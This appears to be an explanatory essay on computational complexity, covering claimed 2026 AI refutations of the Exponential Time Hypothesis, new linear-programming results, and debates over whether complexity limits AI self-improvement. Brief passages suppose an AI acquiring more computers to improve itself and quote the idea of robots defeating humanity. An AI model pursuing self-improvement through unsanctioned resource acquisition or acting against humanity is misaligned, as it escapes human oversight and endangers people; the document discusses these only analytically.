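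SETH implied limits even for problems with polynomial-time algorithms. We can split the n variables of a formula into two halves and list the N = 2^(n/2) settings of each half, noting which clauses each setting satisfies. The formula is satisfiable if an entry from one list and an entry from the other together satisfy every clause. Comparing every pair takes about N² steps, which is 2ⁿ again. A method that needed only N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, contradicting SETH. Researchers derived the quadratic lower bound for sequence alignment by encoding the two lists as two strings of letters.

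Brunner, Demaine and colleagues write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds relied on ETH. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed it, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the disproof could affect about 50 of his own papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

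### How the new algorithms work

OpenAI's model found its disproof on 16 October 2026 and had a version in Lean a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). OpenAI published it on 26 October. Within hours Anthropic announced that its own model had reached a similar proof, also on 16 October and also checked in Lean. Both companies' algorithms do more than decide whether a formula is satisfiable. For any fixed k, they count all the satisfying settings of a k-SAT formula in

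2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes ETH, and because the result holds for every k it refutes SETH too.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms natural, it would be 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. The older 1.307ⁿ algorithms have an exponent of 0.39n at every size, so under these assumptions the new bound would be lower than theirs only beyond about 10⁷⁹ variables.

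*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with an example small enough to check by hand. The example has three variables, x, y and z, and two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses: the four in which y is true, and the one in which y is false while x and z are true. A formula can also count them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b" gets the score 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 if the setting satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two clauses' scores for each setting and adding up the products over all eight settings gives 5.

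Both clauses contain y, so a program can't count the settings for each one separately and multiply the results. It could if the clauses had no variable in common. In a larger formula, splitting 100 variables into two independent groups of 50 leaves 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings to try instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer.

The trick is to replace y in the second clause with (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number the program can set. At T = 0 this equals y, so the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "z or z", which doesn't contain y. The formula then splits into "x or y", which three settings satisfy, and "z", which one setting satisfies, so the whole formula has 3 × 1 = 3 satisfying settings.

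For other values of T the total doesn't count anything, but it follows a straight line, 5 − 2T. The height and slope at one point determine a line. At T = 1 the height is 3 and the slope is −2, so at T = 0 the height is 5, which is the count we wanted.

With more variables, the line becomes a curve of higher degree. The program then needs the curve's height at several values of T where the formula splits, along with its slope, the rate of change of the slope, and so on. These rates of change take a lot of computation because they mix the groups together again. In the example, the second clause changes at the rate z − y, which involves both groups.

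A large formula also rarely splits completely into separate groups of clauses. The algorithm therefore lets clauses in one group use a few summaries of another, such as how many of its variables are true, and tries every combination of the summaries' values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries. Similarly, using fewer values of T means computing more rates of change at each one. OpenAI's construction sets the group size and the number of values of T so that the total work stays well below 2ⁿ for large enough n.

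This method gives a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. OpenAI's better bound comes from a different method that combines tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also uses a network of tables and repeatedly merges groups of them.

### How large a formula has to be

Big-O notation hides the constant C in the exponent, and OpenAI's paper doesn't give its value. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula would need before the bound drops below the 2ⁿ of brute force. A slightly better bound, without the log log n, applies when the number of clauses per variable stays below a fixed limit.

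| Hidden constant C | Variables needed, any formula | Variables needed, limited clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³² | 55 |
| 3 | 10¹²⁶ | 8,100 |
| 5 | 10⁵⁵⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 10³⁵¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a constant of 3 already puts the general bound out of reach. The last column looks more promising, but only if the constant is small. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for formulas of this kind. For random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, the ratio at which formulas shift from satisfiable to unsatisfiable and are hardest for solvers, C is about 600,000. Across all formulas with limited clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no speedup over brute force unless the number of variables plus clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which would make the formula too large for anyone to write down.

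This version of OpenAI's algorithm is unlikely to run faster than its proof guarantees. For fewer than about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, it tries every setting. The interpolation method is also slow on easy inputs. On a chain of clauses, each linked only to the next, an ordinary program counts the solutions in time proportional to n, while OpenAI's way of evaluating the groups takes at least 2 to the power of a multiple of n^(1/3) steps.

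Anthropic's algorithm has a similar problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, worked with Anthropic's Claude models to tighten it. For formulas with one clause per variable, the results, obtained by 30 October, lowered the size at which it overtakes the best older algorithms from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated size is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved that, under the reduction Anthropic uses, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well its constants are tuned, so a practical version would need a different kind of construction.

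Both algorithms are therefore galactic, like universal search, and they led to galactic algorithms for other problems. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had shown that a subexponential algorithm for k-SAT would give one for several related problems, including cancelling as few exams as possible to remove all clashes.

The disproof has not led to subexponential algorithms for problems whose solution must be connected, such as choosing the fewest relay stations that form a single network and are within reach of every other station. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) cut the running time for this problem from 1.8139ⁿ to 1.6991ⁿ, where n is the number of stations. Both are exponential, but for 100 stations the new bound is about 700 times smaller. For any input size that could occur in practice, this is a bigger improvement than the refutation of ETH gives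 for 3-SAT.

Like NP-hardness, ETH never set a numerical limit on how fast solvers could become. It would have been true even if the best 3-SAT algorithm took only 1.0001ⁿ steps.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review of the proofs. The three gave their reactions in an AFP interview published by The Standard. Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years and felt vindicated. He called the result theoretical but thought it might allow much more efficient computing in many settings. Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences. He added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough, and that these might eventually help with data analysis or require stronger encryption. He would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. Majdoddin's lower bound gives some reason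 to think the improvements Impagliazzo described will require new ideas, though AI models have recently produced such ideas quickly.

### What replaced the hypothesis

Paturi was surprised at first, but he said that the research built around ETH would not disappear. The translations between problems are still correct, and only the starting assumption has failed. Researchers could keep most of the results if they found a weaker assumption to replace it.

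Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, found the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) in a 1990 paper by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. SH states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps. To refute it, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent to L raised to a fixed power below 1, such as L^0.99. The new algorithms do not refute SH because they divide the exponent by only about the square root of a logarithm, which grows more slowly than any positive power of L.

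The group proved that SH is equivalent to the same statement about the number of variables in a 3-SAT formula. It follows that old translations carry over almost mechanically. If a translation turns a formula of size s into an instance of size about s^b, then SH rules out any algorithm that takes 2^O(n^(1/b − ε)) steps on instances of size n. Here are two of the group's examples:

| Problem | Size after translation | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
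|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetabling with three slots (3-colouring) | proportional to s | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| A round trip that visits every point once, on a map whose roads never cross (planar Hamiltonian cycle) | proportional to s² | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |

(The bounds also allow for an extra factor that is polynomial in the length of the input.)

In the second example, the size grows to s² because a drawing of the formula can have that many crossings, and the translation has to replace each one with a small piece of map. The loss under SH is slight. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, while n^0.49 is 91.

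SH can't recover bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Suppose each of k departments has k candidates for a committee, and we need to choose one from each so that every pair can work together. Trying every combination takes kᵏ steps, and ETH implied that nothing much better was possible. SH doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ steps. For 100 departments, such an algorithm would take about 10³⁰ steps instead of 10²⁰⁰.

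Stefan Szeider has proposed making the old bound for the committee problem a hypothesis in its own right. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts instead from an older assumption, that no algorithm can take a network of n points and find k that all connect to one another in F(k) × n^c steps, where F can be any computable function but c must be the same for every k. Molter derived seven lower bounds from this assumption, and in six the exponent has the same form as under ETH, including any logarithmic factor. All seven bounds exclude only algorithms for which we can calculate how large an input must be before a given saving appears.

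SH doesn't restore the bounds that depended on SETH, such as the n² bound for sequence alignment, because it doesn't distinguish 2ⁿ from 1.9ⁿ. But the new algorithms work only when clause length is fixed. According to Brunner and colleagues, a version of SETH for clauses of any length is still open. The argument that splits the variables into two lists also works from that version, so a researcher who believes that version of SETH can keep the n² bound.

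None of these replacements warrants much confidence. SH has gone unrefuted for 36 years, but ETH went unrefuted for 27, and most people who used it thought it was secure. Brunner and colleagues end with a section, "Line of Succession", on weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) instead concludes that the refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis. Current techniques can't prove such bounds for ordinary programs, so the paper studies restricted kinds of computation.

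### Linear programming in the worst case

Linear programming has polynomial-time algorithms, so theorists have asked more specific questions, such as whether the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region, runs in polynomial time.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it can take exponential time. Their example is a slightly squashed cube. In two dimensions, the task could be to maximise y subject to

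0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.1x ≤ y ≤ 1 − 0.1x.

The corners are at heights 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. A simplex method that starts at the bottom can reach the top along a single edge, but it can also climb through the other two corners first. The same construction in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, and Dantzig's original rule for choosing an edge can lead through all of them. With 50 variables and 100 constraints, that is about 10¹⁵ steps. Researchers later built similarly slow examples for most other rules.

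Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 avoids corners. It starts with an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, large enough to contain the solutions. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side and draws a smaller ellipse around the rest. It repeats this until the centre satisfies all the constraints. The number of rounds is polynomial, but with 1,000 variables each round shrinks the ellipse's volume by only about 0.05%, which helps explain why the method is slow in practice. Karmarkar's barrier method of 1984 is also polynomial.

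The number of operations in both methods depends on how many digits the numbers in the model have. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is a simpler example, since it always has two inputs but may need more divisions when they are longer. Merge sort, by contrast, has the same maximum number of comparisons whether the items are 3-digit or 300-digit numbers. An LP algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the numbers have, and the numbers it works with don't become too long. In 1998 Stephen Smale put finding such an algorithm on his list of mathematical problems for the next century.

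On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The same release included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and computers have checked the proofs, according to Faisal (2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method at the French research agency CNRS, called these the two big open problems in optimisation and described the result as the end of an era (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

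A strongly polynomial algorithm can still be slow, because the definition allows the number of operations to grow as any fixed power of the problem's size. If an algorithm took n⁴ operations on a problem with n constraints, Bixby's production-planning model, which has 401,640 constraints, would need 2.6 × 10²² operations. That would take about 800 years on a computer doing a trillion operations a second, while CPLEX solved the model in a minute in 2003. Removing the dependence on the number of digits in the input also saves little time in ordinary use, because solvers mostly store numbers to about 16 significant digits and barrier methods often finish in a few dozen steps. The new algorithm is unlikely to make commercial solvers faster unless its ideas can be used inside an existing method.

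### The Hirsch conjecture

The other result concerns how far apart two corners can be. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether a path of at most n − d edges always connects any two corners of a region with n faces in d dimensions. For example, a cube has six faces in three dimensions, and no two of its corners are more than three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Researchers then concentrated on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the distance is always at most some polynomial in n and d. Huiberts recalls that they disagreed about whether it was true.

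If the polynomial Hirsch conjecture had been true, a good enough rule for choosing edges might have made the simplex method polynomial. OpenAI's disproof shows that in some regions the shortest path between two corners is longer than any polynomial bound, so no rule can guarantee a polynomial number of steps from every starting corner. Gil Kalai, who hosted an online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, announced the disproof on his blog (Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). He and Daniel Kleitman had proved in 1992 that the distance is never more than n^(log₂ d + 2), which rules out exponential growth.

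The obstacle comes from having to stay on the edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026), which appeared nine months earlier, shows that if a route may also cut across the interior in certain fixed directions, including those of the edges, the number of steps it needs is always polynomial in the size of the problem.

The 2026 results do not change how fast the simplex method solves an airline's scheduling problem. For half a century, advances in the theory of linear programming have often come without advances in practice, and vice versa, so the results are a poor basis for predicting whether solvers will get faster or slower.

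Theorists have made some progress in explaining the gap, partly by showing that the simplex method has good guarantees for certain kinds of LP. *Strong polynomiality of the simplex method for totally unimodular linear programming problems* (2017) describes Shinji Mizuno's proof that a version of the method is strongly polynomial for a class that includes many transport and assignment problems, provided they are not degenerate. Kafer (2025), in *Solving 0/1 Linear Programs in Strongly Polynomial Time with Simplex*, treats LPs in which every coordinate of every corner is 0 or 1. For LPs in general, Huiberts (2026), in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, proves strong limits on the running time under assumptions about solvers and their inputs taken from the software's user manuals.

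## The argument that computational complexity caps AI, and the replies

NP-hardness tells us little about how fast the next solver will be, but some writers have drawn a much larger conclusion from it. They argue that it limits how capable AI can become, or at least how quickly AI can improve itself. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't refute them, because they only need the weaker assumption that P and NP differ. In outline, the argument is:

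1. Intelligence consists largely of tasks such as planning, drawing inferences, learning from data and designing better AI. In their general form, these tasks are NP-hard or worse.
2. If P and NP differ, the computation that such a task needs in the worst case grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the task.
3. Each further increase in the size of the tasks an AI can handle therefore costs far more than the last.
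4. Even a huge gain in hardware or software makes only slightly larger tasks solvable, and solving a slightly larger task is worth only slightly more.
5. AI will therefore gain little advantage over people, and its attempts to improve itself will soon stall.

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* divides the argument into eight steps. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks every premise is questionable or false.

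### How much larger a task a speedup allows

Suppose a computer has just enough time to solve a task of size 20. The table gives the largest size it could solve in the same time after a 43,000-fold speedup (the figure for linear programming) and after a ten-billion-fold speedup. Genewein and colleagues get the second speedup by extrapolating tenfold yearly growth in effective compute over ten years.

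| Steps the task takes | Largest size after a 43,000-fold speedup | Largest size after a ten-billion-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| n | 860,000 | 200 billion |
| n² | 4,147 | 2 million |
| n³ | 700 | 43,089 |
| 2ⁿ | 35 | 53 |
| n! | 23 | 27 |

A 43,000-fold speedup multiplies the solvable size of the n² task by √43,000, or about 207. It adds log₂ 43,000, or about 15, to the solvable size of the 2ⁿ task, whatever the starting size. If intelligence consists of tasks like these two, even a decade of very fast growth in effective compute will achieve little.

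The table treats every speedup as a fixed factor, which is reasonable for hardware but often wrong for software. Improving a 3-SAT algorithm from 2ⁿ steps to 1.307ⁿ multiplies the solvable size by 2.6, ignoring constant factors. A computer that could handle 100 variables by brute force could then handle about 259. To handle 259 by brute force, it would need to be 7 × 10⁴⁷ times faster. The fourth step of the argument therefore underestimates how much a better algorithm can help with an exponential task.

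Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives a general version of the argument. He defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He argues that even exponential growth is too slow for tasks where the number of steps grows faster than exponentially, such as a task that takes n! steps, and that no amount of growth helps with undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case.

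Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) notes that he had made similar arguments a year before Walsh, but had weighed them against the evidence for an explosion and leaned towards expecting one.

### Naam's model of self-improvement

In 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to AI that designs better AI. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposes that designing intelligence is only an n² problem, not an exponential one, by analogy with the fastest approximate methods in chemistry. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, with the total approaching a doubling of the first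 AI's intelligence.

A simple model reproduces these numbers. Suppose that building an AI of intelligence x takes x² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence I does 4I units in the time available. A human team with I = 1 builds an AI with x = 2. That AI does 8 units of work and builds one with x = √8, or 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent. The next two AIs reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. If the work were instead proportional to x, at 2x units, each AI would be twice as intelligent as the one before, which is the runaway growth that Naam thinks unlikely.

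The ceiling of 4 depends on two assumptions unrelated to n². The first is that every generation has the same time and hardware. Gwern objects that a capable AI would acquire more computers, and in this model ten times as many computers would raise the ceiling tenfold. The second is that every designer starts from scratch. If each AI instead improves the existing design and does only the extra work, x² − I², the series goes 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and keeps rising by almost 2 each time, without a ceiling. This change removes the cap on intelligence, though Naam's conclusion that there would be no sudden takeoff still holds.

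In an earlier version of the post, which Gwern quotes, the new AI was only 70% as intelligent as its designer. Gwern pointed out that the designer could always do better by copying itself.

Naam also gives Intel as a real example. The company used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. This loop helped sustain Moore's law, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Intel is only a partial test of self-improvement, because better chips did not make its engineers more intelligent.

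Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing intelligence grows. As a rough comparison, the MIT scaling experiments' exponent for modern Transformers implies that halving a language model's excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation, a much steeper increase than Naam's n². Language models have nevertheless become far more capable, partly because developers kept increasing the computation they used for training, so steeply rising requirements need not stop progress while the available computation is also growing.

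### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a different argument that is easy to confuse with the one from computational complexity. They used the term "complexity brake" to mean that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make further progress. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their main example, which is that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

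How hard something is to understand has nothing to do with how long it takes to run. A mind could be easy to run on a computer and still take centuries to understand. Everyone understands the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, yet it can be very hard to compute.

Allen and Greaves were responding to Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They thought the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and that understanding the brain in time would take a massive acceleration of science.

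In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen didn't seem to have read his book. He quoted PCAST's linear programming example to show that software also improves quickly. One objection was that he had picked the most favourable case, and Bixby's much lower average improvement of 3,300-fold supports that objection.

Even the average doesn't address Allen and Greaves's doubt that anyone would soon know what a program for general intelligence should compute, because the people who improved linear programming software knew exactly what it had to compute. The later history of AI is a much better reply. Developers trained neural networks on large amounts of data without first understanding the brain, and these networks have been far more capable than Allen and Greaves had reason to expect.

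Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use "complex" in another sense. They argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings are systems whose behaviour no computer model can capture. Their argument doesn't depend on how many steps a computation takes, so faster algorithms wouldn't affect it. But people get by in an unpredictable world with imperfect models of it, and an AI might do the same.

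### A theorem about learning human behaviour

The most formal version of the complexity argument is a proof that learning to behave like a person is intractable. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented, to find a program of limited length that behaves acceptably in new situations.

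The standard for success is very low. If 2 of 16 possible actions are acceptable in each situation, random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. The engineer's program only has to beat that rate by a margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n². With that margin and n = 100, a success rate of 12.51% would be enough. Her method doesn't have to meet even this standard every time.

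The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each consisting of a string x and a single bit y. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable. To see why this could be hard, suppose y comes from a good cipher with a secret key. A short program containing the key predicts y perfectly, but the data look random to anyone without the key.

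If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the examples several times and testing the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program did better than chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and otherwise one probably doesn't. Because no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for learning human behaviour exists either. They infer that anything AI developers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be like a human mind, and call current systems "decoys".

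Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. The engineer needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour, but solving Perfect-vs-Chance requires one that works on examples from any source a computer can sample quickly, including ciphers. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for both sources but never show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of the others. They prove only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

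Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning also leads to false conclusions. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", the mathematics doesn't change, and the conclusion is that no program can learn to label those pictures, which programs have done well since 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The mistake is like calling one particular formula hard to solve because satisfiability, the general problem, is NP-complete.

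Van Rooij and colleagues have some basis for treating human behaviour as close to arbitrary. People can deal with an unlimited range of situations, and with pen and paper they can in principle carry out any algorithm, so examples of their behaviour might include some that nobody could learn from. Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof along these lines. A person who applies a cipher by hand writes down the intermediate steps, and learning may become much easier if the data include them. Learning may be impossible if the data omit those steps or a secret key, but that would be little evidence about whether a machine could think. A repaired proof would also have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and allow for methods that suit the data, as the structure of convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, suits natural images.

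Van Rooij and colleagues also address the objection that existing systems already seem human-like. They reply that rigorous tests keep revealing differences, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". This makes their view hard to test, because they can dismiss any success as the product of a weak test. The reply also doesn't fit the theorem's very low standard. Language models are much better than chance at predicting the next word of text they have never seen, and writing text is a large part of human behaviour. Because the theorem is about growth as n increases, a success at one size can't refute it, but the theorem also can't show that any particular system will fail.

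Guerzhoy claims only to have shown that this proof doesn't rule out human-level AI, not that such AI is possible. Even a repaired proof would apply only to AI that behaves like a person, so an AI that did a job in a very different way could still do it better than people.

### Typical cases and approximate answers

Gwern's main objection to the complexity argument is that the theorems are about exact answers to the hardest instances, which people and machines seldom need. For example, planning is the first task in the argument, and in 2012 Jussi Rintanen translated planning problems into satisfiability problems. One satellite-scheduling problem had almost a million possible actions and became a formula with nearly 20 million variables. Trying every setting of the variables would take more than 10^(5,900,000) steps, but the solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation,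 and never had to undo a choice.

Approximate answers are often enough too, as with the world tour, whose length was within 0.05% of a proven lower bound. Naam cited protein folding as a problem that was still hard after computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times. Simulating the atoms exactly is still feasible only for the smallest systems. But DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 now predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately because it has learned from known structures, without simulating how each one folds.

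It may also be possible to replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that drives badly can follow lines and barcodes on the floor. Codebreaking is probably the best example of a task that complexity does cap, since designers choose ciphers whose typical instances are hard to break. Even so, an intelligence agency that can't break a cipher can often get the message by stealing the key, putting a hidden device in the target's computer or reading the text before it is encrypted.

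Defenders of the complexity argument answer each of these points. Naam warns that an approximate method may give a wrong answer, which could matter a great deal if an AI is redesigning itself. Walsh acknowledges that heuristics often work on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but says that their quality is also limited and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems. The theorems on approximation partly support him, but they limit only what an algorithm can guarantee on every input.

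A commenter in LessWrong's *complexity no bar to ai*, a discussion of Gwern's essay, suggests a more careful defence, which is that complexity is useful evidence of how hard a problem is, especially if we consider approximate answers to average cases instead of exact answers to the worst ones. For example, we have good reason to expect sorting to be easy if it takes n log n steps, and simulating quantum mechanics to be hard if no polynomial-time method can do it.

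The argument that computational complexity caps AI needs evidence that even approximate solutions are hard to find for the planning, inference and learning problems that actually come up. Cryptographers have good evidence of this kind for ciphers, though no proof, but nobody has comparable evidence for intelligence in general.

The same is true of mathematical research. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that people who work on computationally hard problems would never run out of work because some mathematics will always be too hard for computers. Finding a proof of limited length is NP-hard in general, but in October 2026 AI models proved the Unique Games Conjecture and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most true statements with short proofs may still be out of reach for both people and machines.

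### What brains and evolution show

Jaron Lanier complained that few essential algorithms have running times proportional to the size of the input. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil replied that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. The brain finishes many tasks within about a second, so either intelligence doesn't require solving the hard instances of computational problems, or the brain has good enough ways around them.

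This shows that complexity doesn't rule out human-level intelligence, but not that machines can go far beyond it. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit, or that the limit is far above them. Gwern argues that even modest further gains could matter, and compares humans with cats. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Gwern suspects that each added neuron brought less intelligence than the one before, yet only humans went on to reshape the planet.

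Van Rooij and colleagues accept that every human thought may take little computation. In their theorem, the difficulty lies in finding the right program, not in running it. Similarly, anyone who has the key to a cipher can use it in a moment, but finding the key could take longer than the age of the universe.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on LessWrong, conjectures that the difficulty of designing a general intelligence grows exponentially with the length of the program. It suggests that a selection effect could explain how evolution found such a program with limited resources and no plan. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone who wonders about it will live on such a planet, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to find.

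However, AI developers don't have to repeat evolution's search. They start with a huge record of what intelligent beings have written and done, and can train a program to reproduce it. Whether that is easy depends on how learnable human behaviour is, which the proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not settle.

### Small advantages and large numbers

Gwern finally argues that even if hard tasks do limit AI to a slight advantage over people, a slight advantage can decide a contest. A shipping company with a 3% profit margin would raise its profit by a third if better planning saved it 1% of revenue. Complexity theory also doesn't show that the advantage must be slight. Gwern quotes Aaronson as writing that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect methods than ours, not a fast way to solve NP-hard problems.

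Advantages also accumulate. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating, 2882, with Komodo, a leading program of 2016 rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94.

If we ignore draws, Komodo would lose about one game in 16 but only about one best-of-five match in 500.

In chess, however, a player only has to be better than the opponent, and many important tasks have no opponent. A slight advantage can help a planner win a contract from a rival, but it may not be enough for a chemist to simulate a molecule. Naam's argument about self-improvement concerns a task without an opponent, because an AI that can't find the better design it needs gains nothing from being ahead of people. Gwern's reply works well against the claim that AI will have little effect on the world, but neither Walsh nor Naam made that claim.

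Gwern adds that AI could transform society without solving larger problems than people can, because anyone with enough hardware can copy it. According to Genewein and colleagues, ten more years of current trends would make it possible to run more copies of each of today's AI instances than there are people. As the table of task sizes shows, ten billion copies working together on one task that takes 2ⁿ steps would raise the largest solvable n by only 33. But they could instead do ten billion separate jobs, and much of the world's work consists of separate jobs.

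The two sides have different tasks in mind. Walsh considers tasks whose running times grow exponentially or faster, and van Rooij and colleagues consider learning to act appropriately in any situation. Naam sees designing a better AI as the decisive task, and argues that even n² complexity is enough to prevent a runaway. Gwern focuses on the ordinary instances that people and companies face, where approximate methods usually work and a small lead can bring large gains.

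Genewein and colleagues describe the disagreement as being about how effective compute translates into new capabilities. If each new capability takes a fixed multiple of the effective compute that the last one took, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. In the 2ⁿ task, for example, increasing compute tenfold each year raises the solvable size by about 3.3 a year. If capabilities grow in proportion to compute, they grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think it isn't yet possible to say definitively how much, if at all, the need for ever more compute will slow progress. They expect natural limits to end any runaway growth well before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows at what level of capability that would happen.

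## Lower bounds on training and running neural networks

Theorists can try to prove how much computation a language model's operations need because those operations are exactly defined, whereas nobody can define intelligence precisely enough for such a proof. They have closely studied attention, the step in which a Transformer compares every token with every other, and matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. Learning from data also has limits that a faster computer cannot remove.

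### Why attention takes n² steps

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant token j is to token i, it multiplies i's query by j's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ).

If three tokens have scores of 0, 1 and 3, their weights are 4%, 11% and 84%. A text of n tokens has n² scores, so 1,000 tokens need a million and a million tokens need a trillion. (Most language models compare each token only with earlier ones, which halves the number.)

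The quadratic growth of attention's computation matters mainly for long texts. In a standard Transformer layer that represents each token with w numbers, processing a token with the layer's parameters takes about 12w² multiplications, and attending to n tokens takes another 2nw. These are equal at n = 6w, or about 49,000 tokens for w = 8,192. For much shorter texts, even eliminating attention's 2nw multiplications would save little. At a million tokens and the same w, they make up 95% of the total.

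### Attention and document search

In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) asked whether any faster replacement for attention could do everything that attention does. Their test case is a set of n documents, each represented by a list of 1s and 0s showing which key words it contains. The similarity of two documents is the number of key words they share, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers each contains.

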